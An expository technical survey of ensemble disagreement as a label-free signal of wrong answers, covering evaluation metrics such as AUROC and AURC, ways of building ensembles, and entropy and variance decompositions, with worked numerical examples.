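# Disagreement within an ensemble as a sign that an answer is wrong

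## Finding wrong answers without an answer key

Ensemble disagreement helps identify which of a machine-learning system's answers are most likely to be wrong when the correct answers aren't available. Several models answer the same question, or one model answers it several times. The set of predictors is called an ensemble, and each predictor is a member. The operator checks how much the members' answers differ, accepting an answer when they match and having someone review it when they vary widely. Researchers have tried this on image classifiers, chatbots, panels of language models that grade other models' work, and the labels in training data. The method can't detect a mistake that every member makes.

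### From an input to a flag

Every member of the ensemble receives the same input, such as a scan and a question about what it shows. Each returns an output: a label, a set of probabilities over labels, or a sentence. A program compares the outputs and summarizes their differences as one number, the disagreement score. A crude version is the share of members whose answer differs from the most common one. The program flags any answer whose score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. The system then sends the flagged answer to a person for checking, withholds it, or passes the question to a stronger model. Unflagged answers go out as usual.

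*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* tests disagreement as a filter for wrong answers on 706 medical images, each paired with a question. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, answered every question 15 times at a setting that lets the answers vary. The researchers grouped answers with the same meaning and computed a score from the relative sizes of the groups, which is low when most answers fall into one group and high when they are spread across many small ones. Without the filter, the models were right 51.7% and 54.8% of the time. After the researchers dropped every question that scored above 0.3, one of the models was right on 76.3% of the 334 remaining questions.

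That is a large gain, but the filter threw out more than half the questions, including, by simple arithmetic, between 110 and 132 that had been answered correctly. About 79 wrong answers still got through. A disagreement score can't determine whether the trade is worth making, because that depends on the value of a radiologist's time and the harm a wrong reading does.

### Where nobody can grade the answers

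A system in daily use has no answer key, because people ask it things they don't already know. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, treat this as a basic obstacle to using language models safely. An accuracy figure from a past evaluation helps only a little. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that a patient cares how reliable her own test result is, which the average over all patients doesn't show.

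Sometimes the people in charge could not write an answer key. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concerns supervisors who are less capable than the system they supervise. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers tasks that span too many specialisms for any single expert to solve, though a specialist may be able to rule out one option without knowing which of the others is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing safety research will probably produce studies that look compelling but contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything.

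Disagreement is attractive here because the overseer only has to compare outputs. But to learn whether high disagreement scores pick out wrong answers, a researcher needs to know which answers were wrong, so the success rates in this field come from questions that somebody could grade. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* similarly argues that, for now, researchers can reliably test safety methods in general only on models weaker than people. Applying a measured success rate to questions beyond human ability is therefore an extrapolation. Systematic errors are a particular worry for this extrapolation because several members of the ensemble are likely to share them, and so agree on a wrong answer.

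### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data. The standard example is the toss of a fair coin, which even someone who knows everything about the coin can't predict with better than even odds. Noisy measurements and questions with several valid answers also create this kind of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of farm animals receives a picture of a tapir. The picture has a correct label, which the classifier would have learned if it had been trained on tapirs.

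One question can involve both uncertainty that more data would remove and uncertainty that would remain. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar coin that may be biased. A thousand tosses would show whether the coin is biased, but the result of the next toss would still be uncertain.

Ensembles are mostly used to detect epistemic uncertainty. The training data doesn't determine an answer for the tapir, so one member may predict "pig" and another "horse". For the fair coin, good members should agree, each assigning a probability of one half to heads. But if the operator makes each member output a single side, half will output heads and half tails, and their disagreement will look just like the disagreement over the tapir. Disagreement among repeated samples from a language model is ambiguous in the same way.

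Textbooks usually define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition can conflict with the usual mathematical measure of it. In Young's construction, all the training examples come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while the question concerns a second region, where a single hidden bit fixes the label. The uncertainty comes entirely from not knowing that bit. One example from the second region would reveal it, but no number of examples from the first would.

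The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also isn't fixed. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variation can fall on either side depending on the model and the information available to it. For example, Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is available, which shows that what looked like noise was ignorance. The distinction matters mainly after an answer has been flagged, because a better-informed checker can resolve ignorance, by identifying the tapir for example, but can't predict a coin toss.

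### Measuring whether the flags are any good

To test a flagging method, researchers take questions with known answers, compute the disagreement scores without the answer key, and then use the key to check the scores. The most common summary is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

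AUROC can be computed by hand for five answers. Suppose the two wrong answers scored 0.8 and 0.3, and the three right ones scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. There are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and a pair is in the correct order if the wrong answer has the higher score. The 0.8 is higher than all three right answers' scores, while the 0.3 is higher than 0.1 and 0.2 but lower than 0.5. Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair, the convention in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026).

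AUROC doesn't measure how often the system is wrong. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, warn that many methods change the model's answers as well as its scores. Such a method could add mistakes that are easy to spot, which would raise AUROC while making the system worse. The warning applies to ensembles, because pooling the members' predictions often changes the final answer. Very accurate models may also make too few errors to rank. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tests recent models on specialist exam questions, treats four errors per language as too few to judge whether a model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

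The main alternative is the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers rather than withholds, and risk is the error rate among those it answers. To draw the curve, a researcher sorts the answers from the lowest disagreement score to the highest, keeps only the first, then the first two, and so on, noting the error rate each time. The same five answers give this:

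| Answers kept | Coverage | Answer just added | Error rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | right (0.1) | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | right (0.2) | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | wrong (0.3) | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | right (0.5) | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | wrong (0.8) | 40% |

In the fourth row, accuracy at 80% coverage is 75%, compared with 60% for a system that answers everything. This figure is useful to an operator whose staff have time to check one answer in five. The area under the whole curve (AURC) is the average of the last column, about 0.20 here, and lower is better. Withholding answers at random would give 0.40 on average, which is the error rate. A perfect ranking would give 0.13 rather than zero, because full coverage includes every wrong answer.

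Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives some errors far too much weight. In a list of five, a wrong answer with the lowest disagreement score counts in every row, and in the top row it makes the error rate 100%. It adds 0.46 to the average, while a wrong answer in last place adds 0.04. They propose dividing the number of errors by all the inputs instead of only the ones kept, which lowers the first figure to 0.20 and leaves the second unchanged. This changed the ranking of the competing methods on five of their six data sets. It also measures something slightly different. In the radiology trial, 24% of the unflagged answers were wrong, which amounts to 11% of all the questions asked. A patient with an unflagged answer needs the 24% figure, while the 11% figure is more useful for comparing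 whole systems.

### The baseline: one model's own top probability

An ensemble of five models takes roughly five times as much computation to run as one model, so it has to detect wrong answers better than one model can with no extra computation. A classifier normally ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, and gives the answer with the highest probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using that top probability as the warning sign, with a lower probability making the answer more suspect.

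A classifier of handwritten digits gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%, and its answers on random noise 91%, so the probabilities were poor estimates of the chance that an answer was right. They were much better for ranking answers, because right answers tended to get even higher probabilities. AUROC for catching errors was 0.97 on the digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes.

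Top probability is still a hard baseline to beat after ten years. Jaeger and colleagues compared a range of published scores under many different causes of failure, from corrupted pictures to unseen kinds of animal, and none beat top probability in all of them. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found it among the best error detectors on clean images, with an average AUROC of 0.876. They also tried an ensemble that needed little extra compute because its five members shared everything except the last layer. Its averaged top probability reached 0.854, against 0.851 for a single member. Other ensembles may do better, since members that share so much have little room to differ, but the result shows that using five sets of predictions can barely improve error detection.

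Rounding can make the baseline look weaker than it is. Jaeger and colleagues found that computers often round very high probabilities to exactly 1, which leaves many answers tied in the ranking. For one accurate CIFAR-10 classifier, AUROC was 0.95 at high numerical precision, 0.86 at the usual default and 0.69 at a still lower precision, even though the classifier's answers were the same each time. Beating the 0.69 version is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble is better than the baseline at finding wrong answers.

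The baseline applies directly to language models on multiple-choice questions, where it is the probability of the chosen option. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) uses it this way. It is harder to apply to free text because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the probability of a particular wording combines uncertainty about the phrasing with uncertainty about the facts.

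The baseline fails completely on what Gorbett and Jana call confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives high probability. If the model gives 97% to both a right answer and a wrong one, nothing computed from that number alone can separate them. Another model's answer might, and this is the best argument for using an ensemble despite the extra compute.

### Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem

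Much of the research on model reliability concerns out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data. This is easy to confuse with finding errors, partly because both fields report AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary classifier that sorts pictures into apes and bears. The classifier may well correctly label a breed of ape that was missing from its training set, yet mistake an ordinary bear in a familiar setting for an ape. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag the ape, even though its label is correct, and miss the mislabelled bear. The two tasks coincide only when neither label is right, as with a picture of a meerkat.

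Training that makes a network better at detecting unfamiliar inputs can make it worse at detecting its own mistakes on familiar ones. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a network on CIFAR-100, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another. The CutMix copy was better at recognising handwritten digits as foreign to its training data, but worse at telling its mistakes from its correct answers on the kind of pictures it had learned from. They propose using two scores, each with its own threshold, one for whether the input belongs and one for whether to trust the answer. In the comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, scores built to detect unfamiliar inputs did best on wholly foreign images. They did worse than top probability on milder changes, such as blurred pictures or a new breed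 of a known animal, where a classifier can still be right.

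## Making the members: resampled data, random starts, dropout and adapters

The members of an ensemble can disagree only if they differ. A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Training starts from random weights, goes through the training examples in random order, and repeatedly changes the weights to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error on those examples. To make the members differ, a builder can train each one on different examples or with different random choices, or train one network and add randomness afterwards.

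The table compares five common constructions for an ensemble of M members. A pass is one run of a network from input to output.

| Construction | What varies | What stays the same | Training cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Which examples each member receives | Architecture, source of the examples | M trainings | M passes |
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights, order of examples | Architecture, all the examples | M trainings | M passes |
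| Dropout | Which units are off in each pass | One trained set of weights | One training | M passes |
| Several heads | The last layers | The earlier layers | A little over one training | One pass through the shared layers, M through the heads |
| Adapters | Small additions to the weights | A large pretrained model | M short trainings | M passes |

### Resampling the training data

To make a bootstrap member, a program draws N examples at random from a training set of N, putting each one back before the next draw. Some examples come up several times and others never. The chance that one draw misses a particular example is 1 − 1/N, so the chance that all N draws miss it is (1 − 1/N)^N. For large N this is close to 1/e, or about 0.37, so each member is trained on about 63% of the distinct examples.

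Resampling suits learning methods that would otherwise produce the same model every time. Neural networks already vary from run to run, and they tend to be less accurate when resampling leaves out some of the training data. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, compared resampling with random starts on image classification. On CIFAR-10, a single network was right 77.1% of the time, four networks with resampled data 78.4%, and four with different random starts and all the data 80.7%. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a single network of one design trained on all the data was right 58.9% of the time, five with resampled data 55.0%, and five with different random starts 64.1%.

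Lee and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the lost examples, because training on 63% of CIFAR-10 without duplicates reduced accuracy by a similar amount. The lost examples may not fully explain the result, since Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit over simpler ensembles. But these comparisons concern the quality of the pooled predictions. Even in an ensemble with worse predictions, disagreement could still be good for ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

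### Random starts

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training every member on the full data with the same architecture, changing only the starting weights and the order of the examples. The ensemble averages its members' probabilities to produce an answer. They recommended five members. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but ten lowered it only to 18.7%. Five members need five times the storage of one, although they can train at the same time on separate machines.

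Different starts matter because a large network can fit its training examples in many ways, and each run settles on a solution near its starting point. Two members can have different weights and still behave identically, because swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared the predictions of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. The average divergence between the networks' probabilities was 0.384 for separate starts and 0.153 for versions of a network saved during a single run. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of examples produced differences, but the starting weights had the larger effect.

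### Why members agree near the training data

There is an exact formula for what a random start leaves behind in an idealised case: an infinitely wide network trained on squared error until it fits every example perfectly. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, set it out for any number of examples. With a single training input a, whose correct output is y, it reduces to

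f(x) = s(x) + w(x) · (y − s(a)).

Here s is the random output of the untrained network, and f is the output after training. The bracket is the correction needed at a, and w(x) is the share of that correction that carries over to another input x. At a itself, w(a) = 1, so the random start cancels and f(a) = y for every member.

Suppose y is 1 and two members start with outputs of 0.4 and −0.2 at the training input, so they need corrections of 0.6 and 1.2.

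| Input | w(x) | First member, before and after training | Second member, before and after training | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training input | 1 | 0.4, then 1 | −0.2, then 1 | 0 |
| A similar input | 0.9 | 0.5, then 1.04 | −0.1, then 0.98 | 0.06 |
| A very different input | 0.1 | 0.5, then 0.56 | −0.7, then −0.58 | 1.14 |

Training has brought the members' outputs closer together on the similar input and barely changed them on the different one, which is why disagreement can serve as a sign of ignorance. But the correct output y contributes equally to both members, so the gap between them doesn't depend on it. If the training label had been wrong, the members would have disagreed by exactly the same amount, and they would have agreed on the wrong answer near the training input.

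Real networks have finite width, and their random starts also affect how a correction on one input changes the outputs for others. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, split the resulting variation in predictions into parts. In a small test problem, one part grew with distance from the training data, while another depended on the angle between the new input and the data. Some parts shrink as networks get wider. Distance from the data therefore depends on the network's architecture and may not match a person's idea of an unusual picture.

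### Dropout and shared layers

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, which helps to prevent overfitting. Normally every unit is on when the network answers. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving dropout on and running the same input through the network several times. Each pass uses a different selection of units, so it gives a slightly different output. The method works on any network already trained with dropout.

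Members made by dropout are less independent than separately trained ones. Fort and colleagues found that dropout samples made predictions close to those of the original network and didn't reach the different solutions found by training from other random starts. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. Dropout still gave some letters a digit label with high confidence, while the deep ensemble became less confident as it gained members. They also object that if the builder chooses the dropout rate without reference to the data, the spread of predictions partly reflects that choice.

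Another saving is to train one set of early layers and attach several separate branches of later layers. Early layers of image networks mostly detect simple features, such as edges, that vary little between networks. Lee and colleagues tried branching at different depths. In one architecture, sharing the first layer gave 59.6% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as a full ensemble's 59.5%. Sharing all five convolutional layers cut accuracy to 55.3%, below a single network's 56.8%. In a second architecture, sharing improved accuracy from 64.1% to about 65.5% at every depth they tried. Each branch in that architecture was also two to three percentage points more accurate than a separately trained network, so the improvement doesn't show that the branches disagreed more usefully.

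Heads that share a body can't disagree about a feature that the body failed to detect. In an extreme case, Kalita and Singh's ensemble shared everything except the last layer, and it barely beat a single member at catching errors. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey rates ensembles of full, separately trained networks highest for the quality of their uncertainty estimates. It also notes that some methods that measure an input's distance from the training data detect unfamiliar inputs about as well, with much less computation.

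### Adapters for language models

Training several large language models from scratch is too expensive for most builders. A common substitute is to freeze the weights of one pretrained model and train several small additions to it, usually low-rank adapters (LoRA). In *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025), member m replaces a weight matrix W with W + B_m A_m, where B_m is tall and thin, A_m is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. The adapters are trained independently, and the ensemble averages the members' outputs.

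*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses this design to estimate how much of a model's uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. It trains five rank-8 adapters with different random seeds, each for one pass through the data. *RewardUQ* (2026), which studies models that score other models' answers, compares adapters with separate heads. The heads share one internal representation of the text, whereas each adapter can change it.

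An ensemble of adapters takes little storage, but it still multiplies the training time. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that an adapter ensemble needs 3 times the training time and about 3 times the peak memory of a single adapter. Its alternative trains a probability distribution over one adapter and draws the members from that distribution. This took 1.23 times as long as training a single adapter and used 0.3% more memory.

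It is less clear how different the members can be. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes earlier work in which two copies of a network shared only the first part of training, then saw the remaining examples in different orders. The copies ended up in the same low-loss region, and the loss never rose much along a straight line between their weights. Adapters share all of the pretraining, so they probably stay at least as close together. *ST-LoRA* (2026), which applies adapter ensembles to images of farmland, describes the adapters as exploring the area around one trained model, with their rank limiting how much they can express. *Soft Specialists* (2026) trains the adapters together so that they influence one another, instead of relying on separate seeds.

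Results on unfamiliar questions give some reason for caution about adapter-based methods generally. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares several of these methods on Llama 3.1 8B. One of them, C-LoRA, had a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of 6.5 percentage points on the kind of science questions used to train it. On questions from another source, the error was 26 points for chemistry and 30 for physics. Wrong answers may still tend to get lower confidence than right ones, as they did with Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, but a confidence threshold chosen on the first set of questions could let through many more mistakes on the second.

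### Reading the spread as Bayesian uncertainty

A Bayesian begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights before seeing any data. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior, which raises the probability of settings that fit the data well. The ideal prediction averages over all settings, weighted by their posterior probability. This average is impossible to compute exactly for a large network, but Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that the few well-fitting networks in a deep ensemble approximate it well. Gal and Ghahramani derived a similar interpretation for dropout.

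If the members behave like samples from a Bayesian posterior, their spread shows how much the data leave undecided, given the prior and the architecture, and an operator can act on their averaged prediction as a probability. He et al. show that standard deep ensembles of infinitely wide networks do not meet this condition, because random starts supply too little variation to match any posterior. They correct this by adding a fixed random function to each member, which makes the ensemble's predictions more cautious. *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (2022) points out that outside such special cases it is hard to tell whether the approximation is reliable. A more Bayesian ensemble also does not necessarily work better. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* reports that large ensembles of ordinary networks consistently beat ensembles of Bayesian networks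 on data similar to the training data.

Even an exact posterior covers only the answers that the model can represent. Wilson and Izmailov give the example of fitting a curve with a model that can only represent straight lines. As data accumulates, the posterior concentrates on one wrong line, so members sampled from it will agree.

### Reading the spread as variation between reruns

The frequentist reading needs no prior and treats the spread as an estimate of how much the answer would change if someone repeated training with a fresh sample of data and new random choices. A deep ensemble repeats only the random choices. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the variation due to data by training ensembles on many reweighted versions of the same data. Across four tasks, including skin lesions and news articles, it was 0.21 to 0.55 times the variation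 due to training randomness. An ordinary deep ensemble recovered 83% to 94% of the variation due to training randomness. By rough arithmetic, that is 54% to 78% of the total variation.

The spread among members indicates how stable an answer is across runs. A high spread means that another run might well have given a different answer, while a low spread means that another run would probably have given the same answer, which could still be wrong. Suppose five members estimate a quantity as 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, when the true value is 14. Their average squared error is 16.02, of which 16 is the squared distance between their mean and the truth, known as squared bias, and 0.02 is their variance, the only part that the spread reveals.

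Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, produced this failure with ten networks fitted to a curve that wiggles sharply in one region. Regularization, which discourages overly complicated functions, made all ten miss the wiggles, so they disagreed little there. Their estimates of the noise in the data included these errors, although the data had almost no noise. The ten networks also varied less than networks trained on fresh data. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating disagreement within an ensemble as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove.

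Mistakes in the training data have a similar effect. If the people who labelled the farm photographs had called every tapir a pig, all the members would learn to do the same, and resampling wouldn't help. Resampling can help with a single mislabelled picture, because about 37% of bootstrap members are trained without it, whereas every member of a deep ensemble is trained on it. Adapters also inherit the frozen model's pretraining errors unless their own training corrects them. Jiménez and colleagues advise checking for bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge where available.

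## Turning the members' predictions into a score

A member may return an answer alone, a probability for every class, or a number with an estimate of its noise. The type of output determines which disagreement scores a program can compute. With probabilities, the program can distinguish members that are each uncertain from members that are confident in different answers, which it can't do from the answers alone.

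### Counting votes

The vote split, the share of members outside the most common answer, needs no probabilities. Five members that vote 3–2 score 0.4. Five that vote 3–1–1 also score 0.4, although their answers are more scattered. Vote entropy separates the two cases. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) defines it as

−Σ (v_k / M) ln(v_k / M),

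where M is the number of members, v_k is the number of votes for class k, and Σ adds up the classes that received votes. Natural logarithms give the result in units called nats. The 3–2 vote scores 0.673 nats and the 3–1–1 vote 0.950.

*Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) reports vote entropies for a program that labels the words in a sentence. The normalized entropy averaged 0.25 for words that the program labelled correctly and 0.66 for words it got wrong. These averages can't be converted into an AUROC because they don't show how much the two groups overlap.

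Counting votes ranks inputs only coarsely when the ensemble is small. Five members can split in only seven ways, from unanimity to five different answers, so many inputs tie. Vote counts also leave out confidence, so a member that gives "pig" a probability of 51% counts as much as one that gives it 99%.

### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of a set of probabilities p is H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally probable. Predictive entropy is H(p̄), where p̄ is the average of the members' probabilities. It can be high because each member spreads its probability across several classes, or because different members put most of their probability on different classes.

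To separate these causes, the program measures how far each member's p lies from the average, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ p̄) = Σ p_k ln(p_k / p̄_k) = −H(p) − Σ p_k ln p̄_k.

The next step is to average both sides over the members. The factor ln p̄_k is the same for every member, so averaging turns the p_k in front of it into p̄_k, and the last term becomes H(p̄). This leaves

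average KL(p ‖ p̄) = H(p̄) − average H(p).

The left side is the mutual information, so predictive entropy = average member entropy + mutual information. The name comes from a guessing game in which someone picks a member at random and draws a label using that member's probabilities. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that the mutual information is how much the label reveals about which member it came from. It is zero if all members give the same probabilities.

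### The same split with squared probabilities

Entropy can be replaced by U(p) = 1 − Σ p_k², the chance that two labels drawn independently from p will differ. For any class, the average of the members' squared probabilities equals the square of their average plus their variance. Adding this up over the classes gives

U(p̄) = average U(p) + variance,

where the variance is the sum, over classes, of the members' average squared distance from p̄_k. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use this identity to separate an ensemble's disagreement from its members' own uncertainty.

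The table applies both identities to two members and two classes.

| | Both give 0.5/0.5 | One gives 0.99/0.01, the other 0.01/0.99 | Both give 0.99/0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.056 |
| Average member entropy | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.637 | 0 |
| U of the averaged prediction | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.020 |
| Average member U | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
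| Variance | 0 | 0.480 | 0 |

Predictive entropy can't distinguish the first two cases, because the averaged prediction is 0.5/0.5 in both, but mutual information and variance can. When both members give 0.99/0.01, predictive entropy and mutual information are near zero whether the first class is right or wrong, because neither formula includes the correct label.

Abe and colleagues prove a related result about the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a prediction and the correct answer. The averaged prediction's Brier score is lower than the members' average score by exactly the variance. Suppose the first class is correct in the middle case. The members' Brier scores are 0.0002 and 1.9602, which average 0.980, while the averaged prediction scores 0.500. The difference is 0.480 and would be the same if the second class were correct.

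Researchers often use the members' average entropy to measure noise and the mutual information to measure ignorance, though this interpretation is disputed. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) describes mutual information as closer to a measure of conflict than of ignorance.

### The total or the disagreement term

If both members give 0.5/0.5 and their probabilities are accurate, the ensemble's answer is wrong half the time, yet its mutual information is zero. An operator who used only disagreement to decide which answers to withhold would therefore miss this case. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, show that total uncertainty is the right score for this decision, because answers are best withheld in order of expected loss, and total uncertainty is the ensemble's own estimate of that loss.

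The right measure of total uncertainty depends on the loss. Predictive entropy matches a loss based on the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, and U matches the Brier score. If the loss is the same for every wrong answer, the total is 1 − max p̄_k, one minus the ensemble's top probability. This is Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline applied to the averaged prediction. The corresponding disagreement term is the average, across members, of the difference between a member's top probability and the probability it gives the ensemble's answer. This term is zero whenever all members give the same class their highest probability, even if their confidence varies.

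Hofman and colleagues tested the three totals with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees). Each total worked best for its own loss. With only two classes, all three rank inputs identically. The proof assumes that the ensemble's probabilities are reasonably accurate, so it doesn't establish what to do when members are overconfident. The disagreement terms did well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 detected CIFAR-100 pictures with an AUROC of 0.860 using mutual information, 0.852 using variance and 0.762 using the error-based term.

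*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing the score according to which model supplies the answer. If one member supplies the answer and the others only check it, the score should measure how far the others' probabilities are from that member's, instead of treating all members alike.

### Comparing members in pairs

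Another way to use full probabilities is to compute the KL divergence from each member to every other member and average the results. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) proposes this score and shows that it is never smaller than the mutual information. In the middle case of the table, the score is 4.50 and the mutual information is 0.637.

The average pairwise divergence has no upper limit. If the two contradictory members become more confident, giving 0.999/0.001 and 0.001/0.999, it rises from 4.50 to 6.89, while the mutual information rises only from 0.637 to 0.685. A member that gives a class zero probability can make the divergence infinite. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a bounded alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each member of a pair with the pair's average. For an ensemble of two, this is the same as the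 mutual information.

Pairwise scores also become slow for large ensembles. Five members form 10 pairs, but a hundred form 4,950.

### Numerical predictions

Suppose two members estimate a tapir's weight from a photograph. One predicts 200 kg and the other 240 kg, each with a noise variance of 100, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 kg. The law of total variance states that

total variance = average noise variance + variance of the members' means.

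The average noise variance is 100. The means lie 20 kg either side of their average of 220 kg, so their variance is 400 and the total variance is 500. The disagreement score is the variance of the means, 400. Calculating it requires only the members' means, while splitting the total variance into noise and disagreement also requires each member to estimate its own noise.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) finds that the variance of the members' means loosely matches mutual information when each member's prediction is close to a bell curve with roughly constant noise. The two measures can differ when predictions have several peaks. For example, one member might give equal odds to a 100 kg calf and a 300 kg adult, while another confidently predicts 200 kg. Both predictions have a mean of 200 kg, so the variance of the means is zero even though the predictions are very different.

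*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) applies the same law to classification by treating each class as a yes-or-no outcome. The noise term for a class is the average of p_k(1 − p_k), and the disagreement term is the variance of p_k. Summing over the classes gives the identity for U.

### The bias of small ensembles

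Mutual information measures how far the members' predictions are from their average. A small ensemble tends to underestimate it, because the average of a few members lies closer to those members than the average of a very large ensemble would. Christensen and colleagues prove this for members drawn independently from the same source. Mutual information also can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of members or the number of classes, whichever is smaller, so two members can never score above 0.693, even on ImageNet, where a thousand classes would allow 6.9.

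Variance has the same downward bias, but multiplying it by M/(M − 1), where M is the number of members, corrects this on average. The factor is the same for every input, so it doesn't change the ranking. Mutual information has no such factor, and its bias varies between inputs, so the bias can change the ranking. A threshold chosen with five members may also flag too many answers when the operator moves to ten. The average pairwise KL divergence avoids the bias because it doesn't use the ensemble's average.

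Christensen and colleagues correct mutual information with the jackknife, which recomputes the score with each member left out in turn:

corrected score = M × (score with all members) − (M − 1) × (average score with one left out).

In their tests on image classifiers, the correction mostly stopped the average score from rising with ensemble size. They warn that it can fail for very small ensembles, especially when predictions are close to 0 or 1. It fails for the two contradictory members, for example. Leaving out either one leaves a single member, whose mutual information is zero, so the corrected score is 2 × 0.637 = 1.274, even though the true value for two classes can't exceed 0.693.

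Noise can inflate the spread of numerical predictions. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) compares models that each produce five simulations. The average of five simulations still has a fifth of the variance of a single simulation, so even identical models would appear to disagree. Subtracting this excess lowered the estimated disagreement between the climate models but did not change the study's main conclusions. The same correction applies whenever a program estimates each member's mean from a few noisy outputs.

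### Which classes the members dispute

A single score doesn't show whether members are torn between two harmless diagnoses or between a harmless one and a dangerous one. When members' probabilities are close together, mutual information is approximately

½ Σ (variance of p_k) / p̄_k,

a relationship for which Jain and Bates prove a version that holds as the training set grows. The division makes small probabilities count for more. If two members give a class 0.49 and 0.51 in a two-class problem, the mutual information is about 0.0002. If they give it 0.01 and 0.03, it is about 0.0027, although the variance is the same.

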